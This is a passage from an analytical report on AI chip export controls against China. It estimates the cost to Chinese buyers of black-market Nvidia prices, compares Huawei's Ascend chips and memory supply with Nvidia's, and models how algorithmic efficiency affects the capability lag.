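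The result depends heavily on assumptions about demand. The next table varies the number of chips that China would have bought with access. It also replaces linear demand with a curve on which each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by a fixed percentage. On such a curve, most of the companies priced out valued the chips only a little above the American price.

| Chips bought with access | Loss with linear demand | Loss with curved demand |
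|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $17 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 million | $31 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 million | $59 billion | $31 billion |

Whatever the shape of demand, if buyers would take 1 million chips at the American price, the loss is at least $5.6 billion, the extra paid for the 100,000 chips they still buy. It is at most $56 billion, the premium multiplied by all 1 million. The lower rows are probably less realistic than the first, because a million B300s would cost almost $69 billion even at the American price, and Chinese AI companies earn far less than American ones.

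The choice of price matters even more. With the same quantities and linear demand, the estimated loss is $68 billion at the September contract price and $136 billion at October's price for immediate delivery. The higher estimate is about twice what the million chips would have cost at American prices. That is hard to believe, so October's price probably reflects a few desperate buyers and some speculation.

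### How far to trust the prices

Many of the prices are offers from anonymous traders, and it's unclear how many servers are sold at those prices. One broker in Caijing's investigation spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. He once waited for hours with 40 or 50 other people outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, and the others all turned out to be brokers too. The one server he came close to obtaining was available only to a buyer who would also order eight more for later delivery. When dozens of brokers pass around a single genuine order, it can look like strong demand. By December, a Shenzhen reseller cited by 方 said B300 servers had been out of stock for some time, so buyers may not have been able to get one at the $3 million price.

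Rental income provides a check on these offers. A server bought for 7 million yuan in April would have earned back its price in about three years at the highest reported rent, before electricity and other costs. By October the price was over 17 million. A server bought then would have taken almost five years to earn that back, even at that month's American rent, which was considerably higher than the Chinese rent in April. Few companies would accept such a long payback period for a machine that Nvidia won't repair and that newer chips will soon outclass, unless they expected rents to keep rising or urgently needed a server inside China.

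Rents may be a better guide than purchase prices to what an hour of computing is worth. As long as Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia or Japan, they had little reason to pay much more than the world price to rent at home. This fits the summer reports that a B300 server cost at least twice as much to buy in China as in the United States, but about the same or somewhat more to rent. So the high purchase price applied mainly to companies that needed chips in China, for instance because they couldn't send their users' data abroad. Applying that premium to all of China's missing chips would overstate the loss.

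Beijing's own policy also contributes to the premium, so not all of it is a cost of American export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customs blocked H200s that Washington had approved for export, which pushed buyers towards smuggled chips and raised their price. But the customs block can't explain most of the autumn increase, because H200s began to arrive in August and the price of a B300 still roughly doubled between the summer and October.

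The American price may also understate what Chinese companies would pay if they had access. At the end of October, renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At that rate, a $550,000 server rented out around the clock would earn back its cost in about a year. Returns that high suggest more companies wanted servers at $550,000 than could get them. Orders from China for a million more chips would have pushed the price up for everyone. A 20% increase would cut the premium in the example to $42,500 and the buyers' loss to about $23 billion.

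Price changes in November helped to separate the effect of denial from that of worldwide scarcity. After the United States restricted remote access, chips intended for Chinese customers became available to everyone else. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s, some meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus. The rental index fell 7%, to $7.19, by 24 November. But in China, B300 rents rose by almost 10% from the middle of the month, according to 方.

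Chinese rents therefore rose by about 18% relative to rents elsewhere within a few weeks. Worldwide scarcity can't explain this, since it would have pushed both prices in the same direction. The change is much smaller than the jump in server prices, but the rule was only days old and existing data centres still had time to comply.

Domestic chips limit how high the premium can go, because at some price a buyer will switch to Huawei. A low premium could mean that Chinese substitutes are good and buyers lose little. It could also mean that the government is subsidizing the difference or discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Thubron notes that Beijing has urged companies to avoid the H20. Subsidies are a cost to the state that the buyers' loss leaves out, and official pressure can make the premium smaller than it would be if companies chose freely. In 2026, Huawei's newest chip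 was in short supply and its software was well behind Nvidia's, so domestic chips evidently did not hold the premium down much.

A company also considers only what it will earn from a chip. If a hospital or a small manufacturer gains more from an AI model than it pays for the service, that extra gain doesn't affect what the developer will pay for chips. The same is true of the benefits from military uses and from research that other companies later copy. These spillovers make the buyers' loss smaller than the national loss. Competition has the opposite effect, because a developer may pay a great deal for chips that help it take customers from another Chinese developer, even though China gains little from the switch. There is no good estimate of either effect, but the spillovers are probably larger if AI becomes a general input to the economy.

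### Who receives the premium

Money that one Chinese company pays another stays in China. When a Shenzhen trader buys a server for 10 million yuan and resells it for 15 million, the buyer is 5 million worse off and the trader 5 million better off. The same is true when Chinese owners of older chips charge more to rent them out. Caijing interviewed an investor who built a data centre in Guizhou before prices rose, filled it with Nvidia servers and rented it all to a large internet company. Her only regret is that she didn't buy more servers. Value-added tax also stays in China. It makes up about 1.2 million yuan of the 10.3 million in the September contract.

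Payments to smugglers and intermediaries abroad are a loss to China, and so is the cost of shipping servers through several countries to hide their destination. Much of the premium seems to leave the country this way. Caijing found that companies set up outside China to obtain and forward the servers made large profits, while small brokers in China earned little. The broker who spent two months searching would have received about 33,500 yuan for each server, or 0.2% of the October price. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over one such operation. They allege that a company posed as the final user to buy servers from Supermicro, with help from insiders at the Taiwanese branches of Nvidia and Supermicro, and that the servers passed through a company in Japan.

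In the example, the extra payments on chips still bought come to $5.6 billion. If all of that money left China, the national loss would equal the buyers' loss of $31 billion, before any spillovers. If it all stayed in China, the loss would be $25 billion. Where the money goes therefore changes the total by at most 18%, because most of the loss comes from chips that Chinese companies never buy, and no middleman profits from those. It would matter more if smugglers met a larger share of demand. If Chinese companies would have bought 500,000 chips with access instead of a million, the extra payments would be a third of the buyers' loss.

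If a coalition stopped all smuggling, it would end these payments and eliminate the black-market price. Analysts would then have to estimate the value of the missing chips from what companies earn with the computing power they still have.

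## How far domestic chips replace the ones denied

A Chinese company that can't get an Nvidia chip may be able to buy one from Huawei, whose Ascend series makes up most of China's domestic supply. How much the company loses depends on how fast those chips are and how many Huawei can make. In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce computing power equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips that year, while Nvidia would produce the equivalent of 23 million, about 26 times as much.

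### Fewer chips and slower ones

Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips to Huawei's 1.5 million, or 3.9 times as many. Its average chip counts for 3.9 H100e and Huawei's for 0.59, so Nvidia's chips are also 6.6 times as fast on paper. H100e leaves out how much of its rated speed a chip reaches in practice:

useful computing power = number of chips × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved.

Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so it is about five times as fast as the Ascend 950 on eight-bit numbers. On four-bit numbers it is 6.75 times as fast, at 13.5 petaflops to the Ascend's 2 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second).

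The 950 is also slower than Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C, which counts as about 0.8 H100e. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took this as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI points to a change in who makes the processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, reportedly made many of those in the 910C, but for the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, whose process is less mature. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably cut the processor area from about 1,330 square millimetres to 800 to get more working chips.

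Some 950s fall short even of the roadmap. Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that Huawei sells the chip in several grades because only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet the target. Huawei promised an eight-bit speed of 1,000 teraflops in the roadmap, but the published figure for the 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, is 804, according to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*.

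The hardest factor to compare is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves. The 910C is rated at 80% of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well, McGuire reports. By that measure, Huawei's chip achieved about three-quarters as large a share of its rated speed as Nvidia's did. If that held for all of Huawei's chips, Nvidia's advantage in useful computing power would be about 35 times instead of 26.

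In more recent training figures, Huawei and Nvidia chips differ less in how much of their rated speed they reach. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes training a model with 505 billion weights on 384 Ascend 910Cs, which ran at 19.1% of their rated speed and lost 31% of the time to communication between chips. Nvidia's B300s reached 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The models and clusters were different, so the similar percentages don't prove that Huawei's software is as good as Nvidia's. Each B300 still did about 470 teraflops of useful work, compared with about 135 for each 910C.

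### Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips China may buy

A Chinese buyer may also be able to replace a B300 with a weaker Nvidia chip that the US government allows. The table compares these options, using specifications from Epoch AI and McGuire. It includes the B30A, which Nvidia designed for China but never got permission to sell there.

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
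|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B30A | 1.25 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8 |

The H200 is twice as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic and has 20% more memory bandwidth. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H200 and has 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. If a developer can use four-bit numbers, the B300 is almost seven times as fast, because the H200 has no circuits for them. Huawei doesn't plan to sell a chip that beats the H200 until the Ascend 960, which its roadmap lists as due in late 2027.

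McGuire calculated that if Nvidia had sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far smaller. Three million H200s would have provided about 3.4 times the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, but would have been only about 9% of Nvidia's output. Permission to buy that many chips, even of a three-year-old design, would therefore do more for China than its whole domestic industry, so the exclusion penalty a coalition can impose depends heavily on whether its members also withhold older chips.

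### Why memory limits output now

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production of its best chips much more than processors do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC could supply enough processors for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. But each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, and the paper projects that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will produce about 2 million stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

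Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has filled much of the gap. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Chinese companies built up about 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of this stockpile in 2026.

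Huawei also designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It is built for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's prompt. A chip can process thousands of fragments of the prompt together, so slow memory matters less than it does in decode, when the model writes its answer one fragment at a time. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper memory similar to the type found in phones. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

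Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 combines four sources of memory:

- 750,000 950PRs with memory other than HBM, probably made in China;
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall below a million chips in 2026, partly because they considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference. The 950PR accounts for most of the difference between that forecast and Epoch AI's 1.5 million, which is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts that assume Huawei will keep making the same chips with fewer parts.

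Huawei's output still depends heavily on foreign memory. Without it, Huawei would make about 990,000 chips, worth roughly 500,000 H100e, or 43% less computing power than Epoch AI expects. If a coalition withheld finished chips but allowed memory exports, China would have a much better substitute for the chips it was denied. If Huawei had enough HBM for the 5 million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could support, those chips would provide about 4 million H100e, more than the 2.8 million that IFP assumed China would buy from Nvidia.

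### Why chip density will limit it by 2028

China's memory shortage should ease. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of silicon wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these numbers to project what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, then splits Nvidia's advantage into two factors:

advantage in output = advantage in usable memory × advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory.

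- In 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200.
- In 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

The advantage in 2026 is much larger than in the earlier comparison because this one excludes the 950PR and all foreign memory. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its original size, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte more than triples. If Huawei had as much usable memory as Nvidia in 2028, it would still produce only about a ninth as much computing power.

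Huawei's AI chips trail Nvidia's because Huawei can fit fewer transistors on a chip. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The best mass-production process at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, which would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip, against 137 million for Huawei.

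Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950. Denser transistors would contribute only about 20%. Most of the rest would have to come from larger pieces of silicon or more of them in each package, which means more defects and a bigger loss whenever a package fails. Even if the plan succeeds, the 970 will only roughly match the B200 that Nvidia launched in late 2024.

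### What a Chinese substitute costs

Huawei's chips are much worse value for arithmetic than for memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, half the $40,000 it uses for Nvidia's B300.

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Extra cost with Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 teraflops | 0.34 teraflops | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes a second | 0.2 gigabytes a second | none |

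The penalty is therefore larger for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, than for decode, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth. For developers who train with eight-bit numbers, the extra cost is closer to 2.5 times. These ratios change in proportion to the assumed price, so a $30,000 950DT would be 50% worse on both measures. Memory for it is also scarce, so buyers may not be able to get one at any of these prices.

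Black-market prices suggest that many buyers can't replace the denied chips with domestic ones. By October 2026, a smuggled B300 server cost about $310,000 per chip and provided less than half as much four-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT at Epoch AI's price. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that if they could get as many Ascends as they wanted and run the same software on them.

Data centres give a more complete picture of costs, because they include electricity and buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses 910B and 910C chips. It has 81,000 H100e of computing power, cost an estimated $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts for its computers:

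- $6.4 billion ÷ 81,000 ≈ $79,000 per H100e;
- 170 megawatts ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.

The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, uses less than half as much power as Horinger for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI put its power at 946 megawatts in September 2026, and estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 therefore has nearly 1.2 million H100e and uses about 0.8 kilowatts for each.

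The difference in construction cost is less certain. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so they are probably based on a standard cost per megawatt rather than on what Huawei paid. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $31,000 per H100e, which is plausible because B300 servers alone cost about $27,500 per H100e in the United States.

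A later expansion of Horinger looks worse by this measure. Epoch AI projects that a building for Ascend 950DTs, due to open in early 2028, will add 37,000 H100e, cost $5.1 billion and use 135 megawatts, or about $138,000 and 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The 950DT is slower than the 910C at eight-bit arithmetic but has faster memory, so measuring in H100e understates the building's value for inference.

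### Huawei's chips in use

DeepSeek's experience shows how much harder training has been than inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but Epoch AI reports that they couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, and its next model came out late. In 2025, then, even a very capable developer with direct help from Huawei couldn't count on Ascend for its most important training run. This one failure doesn't reveal whether the cause was faulty hardware, immature software or a badly chosen design.

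By December 2026, DeepSeek had released the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the system already handled substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published the hourly revenue per chip at 80% load, which was 117.9 yuan for an Ascend 950DT and 318.1 yuan for an unnamed rival chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from the software's hardware requirements that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

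Huawei's chip thus earned 37% as much as its rival, although it is rated for only about 18% of a B200's arithmetic performance. If the 950DT costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes in its comparison with the B300, DeepSeek pays about 35% more for the same amount of inference. That premium is far smaller than the one for arithmetic, which costs 2.5 to 3.4 times as much.

The size of the gap depends on how many users each chip serves at once. The 钛媒体 analysis reads the following decode speeds from DeepSeek's charts:

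| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT (fragments a second) | B200 (fragments a second) | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With only eight users, most of the B200's extra computing capacity goes unused. According to the analysis, the speed DeepSeek gives its customers suggests that its live service runs at about 64 users per chip. In prefill, the Ascend reaches about 37% of the B200's speed at any batch size.

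These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and they cover only two hours on one type of machine with one model (大G看科技, 2026, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*). About 97% of the text users sent repeated earlier input, which DeepSeek could retrieve from storage instead of processing again. A service with fewer repeats would do more prefill. But the software is public, so other companies can test the results, and the ratio of about a third to a half is consistent with the chips' specifications.

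Chip supply was a tighter limit than chip quality. When DeepSeek launched its V4 model, it warned that it couldn't serve the model at full capacity until Huawei's new systems arrived in the second half of 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. In December, MiniMax's founder gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

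Some Chinese organisations have trained large models entirely on domestic chips. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a series of models that the state-owned operator China Telecom trained on Ascend chips, the largest of which has over a trillion weights. In November 2026, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion weights that it trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The model tied for third on the agent tasks of the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE and came third in coding, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

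These models prove that thousands of Ascends can complete a long training run, which DeepSeek's failure had left in doubt, but not that using them makes commercial sense. China Telecom's cluster had the computing power of about 6,500 H100e, roughly a sixth of what Tencent rented in its deal with a Japanese cloud company. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the researchers also had to redesign the model around the 910C. As of June 2026, none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, and pre-training is the longest and most demanding stage of training (Shen, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026).

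Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and it needs less computing power than that initial training. A group that included Huawei used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). The chips reached 34.9% of their rated speed (快科技, *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练*, 2026). The run took just over 1,500 steps at 27 seconds each, or about 11 hours. It is good evidence that the software can handle a model of that size, but it was too short to show much about reliability over the months that a frontier run can take.

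### The case for a better substitute

Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and has the computing power of about 300 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips and, when built with B300s, has the computing power of about 180 H100s. Huawei plans to ship a version of CloudMatrix with 8,192 chips in late 2026.

These systems suit models made of many specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which process each fragment of text. When the experts are spread over more chips, each chip holds and reads fewer weights. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages between chips in this arrangement are only two bytes long, so slower links matter less.

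Epoch AI accepts that Huawei competes best in linked systems, but doubts that the advantage will hold at 8,192 chips. Every chip in the smaller CloudMatrix system can communicate with every other at full speed, whereas messages between distant chips in the larger system pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how serious this is. McGuire objects that linking chips doesn't increase the number Huawei can make. Even in his most generous case, which assumes twice as many chips as his central estimate, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by the end of 2027. He expects Nvidia to make almost 300,000 comparable racks over the same period.

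McGuire's argument is convincing for national totals but weaker for the best model China can train, because one developer needs only a few of these systems. DeepSeek reportedly plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DTs (Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). At the power use Epoch AI projects for the 950DT building at Horinger, a gigawatt would power about 560,000 chips, more than the 320,000 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The memory shortage therefore constrains even a single developer's plan.

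China's ample electricity reduces the cost of computing only slightly. At Horinger, one H100e uses about 18,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $900 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Its construction cost of $79,000, spread over five years, is nearly $16,000 a year, so free electricity would reduce the total by only about 5%. Abundant power mainly helps by letting China run large numbers of inefficient chips, which a state with a strained grid could not do.

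Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis are more optimistic about China's industry than Epoch AI or McGuire, but the disagreement is smaller than it seems. They think SMIC can make several times as many processors as Huawei can use, but they agree that memory is the bottleneck and conclude that export controls have worked. McGuire's central estimate of Huawei's 2025 production was about half of theirs. But he calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, a generous assumption, it would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's later estimate is almost the same.

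Analysts disagree more seriously about software. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's programming system, years behind CUDA, the Nvidia equivalent that most AI developers use. Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek's live service supports their view on inference. On training, the evidence still favours Epoch AI, because no leading Chinese developer has publicly shown a frontier model pre-trained on Ascend. That may change soon, since 赵 cites several reports that DeepSeek will train its next model on Huawei's next generation of chips.

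### How denial helps Huawei

Export controls remove Huawei's strongest competitor. Companies that would have chosen Nvidia buy Ascends instead, and their engineers find faults that Huawei can fix. Shan and Patel describe Huawei's relationship with DeepSeek as an exchange. Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which has a leading model, can't buy enough computing power.

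DeepSeek has already improved the software available to everyone who uses Huawei's chips. In September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six basic components that it had built for Nvidia's chips, 赵 reports. After an update in November, some of this code used 98.5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity in prefill. Smaller companies can now use the same code without hiring the engineers who wrote it. Huawei also learns early how new models work and can design its next chips to suit them.

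Better software can remove only part of the exclusion penalty. If the percentage of rated speed that Huawei's chips now reach is three-quarters of Nvidia's, matching Nvidia would raise their useful output by a third. That gain is worth having, but Nvidia produces 26 times as much rated computing power as Huawei. Closing the rest of the gap takes memory and denser chips, which Huawei can't get from customers' feedback on its software.

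A protected market doesn't increase Huawei's output right away, because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. The extra demand raises output slowly, by making it safer to invest in factories. Huawei's output grew from about 507,000 chips in 2024 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026, but it is unclear how much of that growth came from the denial of foreign chips. Patel and colleagues argue that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began and would keep building one even if Nvidia's chips were freely available. If they are right, Huawei would have made most of its chips without the denial, so those chips don't offset the loss from it. Meanwhile, the controls on memory and chipmaking tools have kept Huawei's output well below what it could have been.

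Del Sozzo and colleagues find little historical or current evidence that performance gaps created by export controls last long. The history of earlier technologies supports this over decades, but a government deciding whether to join a coalition will care most about the next several years.

### The pace to 2030

Epoch AI's projections suggest that the penalty will grow before it shrinks. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2028, while Nvidia would make the equivalent of nearly 100 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would let Huawei make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s.

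The next table shows how this could affect China's new chip supply each year. It assumes that with access, China would buy a tenth of Nvidia's output and Huawei would make as many chips as it does without access.

| Year | Huawei's output (H100e) | Nvidia's output (H100e) | Share of new supply lost through denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | 72% |
| 2028 | 1 million | 100 million | 91% |
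| 2030, if Nvidia stops growing after 2028 | 15 million | 100 million | 40% |
| 2030, if Nvidia doubles its output after 2028 | 15 million | 200 million | 57% |

The result for 2028 is a little too high because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. But even if those doubled Huawei's output, China would still lose 83%. The results for 2030 are much less certain because they depend on a rapid expansion of memory production and on the specifications of a chip that Huawei hasn't yet described. If both assumptions hold, the loss will fall considerably within two years, although Nvidia would have to stop growing for it to fall as far as 40%.

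After 2030, much depends on whether Huawei can stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking would let it fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips because small chips contain fewer defects. In an example from Epoch AI, the same defect rate that lets 70% of phone-sized chips work would let only 12% of the largest AI chips work. A stack needs two good chips, so about half of the phone-sized stacks would work but only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship Feynman.

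Export controls would hinder chip stacking less than they have hindered making denser chips. China can still import most of the machines that align and bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of them, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The controls do cover some of the equipment for etching and filling the vertical connections between layers, which Huawei will need to stack more than two layers.

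## Whether better algorithms and distillation shrink the loss

A Chinese developer that can't get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by using better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, has improved so quickly that a model that once needed one of the world's largest clusters may need only a small one a few years later. But better algorithms alone may not make up for the loss of chips, because the leader can use them too and runs them on more chips.

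### Effective compute and the time to catch up

Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of training compute and the excluded state has 10, and both adopt an algorithm that is six times as efficient. The leader's effective compute rises to 600 and the state's to 60. The state is now much closer to matching the model the leader built with its original 100 units, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

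Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these two results the access effect and the performance effect. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Under the performance effect, a given investment buys more performance, for the leader as well as everyone else. In their model, the largest investors reach each new capability first, and by the time smaller companies and eventually individuals reach it, the largest investors have moved further ahead.

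The access effect determines the capability lag, which is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the excluded state reaching it. If the state's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it is G^t times as large after t years. The state reaches the leader's present level when G^t equals the compute gap, so

capability lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(annual growth in effective compute).

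With a tenfold gap:

- if efficiency rises sixfold a year and the state's compute stays fixed, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months;
- if the state's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold and the lag is about 10 months;
- if efficiency only triples each year and compute stays fixed, the lag is about 25 months.

The 2.5-fold growth is the worldwide annual rate since 2024 for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A state under a chip ban may not match that rate. If its compute grew 1.5-fold a year while the leader's grew 2.5-fold, it would take 13 months to reach the leader's present level, but it would reach the leader's level of two years from now 18 months after the leader did.

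The lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, so cutting the state's compute by a given percentage always adds the same delay. At 15-fold annual growth, halving the state's compute adds about three months, whether the state started with half of the leader's compute or a hundredth.

Some of the lag would exist even with access to chips. The part that denial causes is

added lag = ln(compute with access ÷ compute without access) ÷ ln(annual growth in effective compute).

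Under IFP's assumptions about Chinese demand, a ban with no leaks would deprive China of 87% of its new computing power. With access, it would have almost eight times as much. At 15-fold annual growth, that difference adds about nine months of delay. A loss of 14%, the lowest of the earlier estimates that include smuggling, adds less than a month. Both results assume that training compute falls in proportion to the supply of new chips. A government could shorten the delay by reserving more of its chips for training, but that would leave people and companies with fewer chips for running the models.

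The lag also doesn't measure how much AI a state can run. For example, a state might have 20 units of computing power for inference when it would have 50 with access. If inference becomes six times as efficient, the state can do what used to take 120 units, but with access it could do what used to take 300. Denial still reduces the amount of AI it can run by 60%, and the shortfall has grown from 30 of the old units to 180. Better algorithms shorten the delay but don't reduce the share of AI use that the state loses.

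### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rises with compute by comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods. Their central estimate is that capability rises by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier, 0.297 units a year, to algorithms. Achieving that improvement through compute alone would require e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute each year.

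The weakest figure here is the 0.168, which is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models. With Llama 2 alone, the estimated efficiency gain is about fourfold a year, and with Llama 3.1 it is about 20-fold. The estimate is higher when a model gains less from extra compute, because more of the observed progress must then come from algorithms. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

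Other estimates vary almost as much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3-fold a year for pre-training alone, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) implies slower progress in pre-training, about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

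The following table shows how long a state with a tenfold gap would take to reach the leader's present level at some of these rates.

| Annual gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Lag if compute is fixed | Lag if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 68 months | 21 months |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at the frontier | 30 months | 15 months |
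| 3.5-fold | The whole process | 22 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | The whole process | 12 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | Highest published estimate | 7 months | 6 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more when the state's compute stops growing. If a coalition cut off every source of new chips, the resulting delay would therefore be hard to predict, somewhere between half a year and several years.

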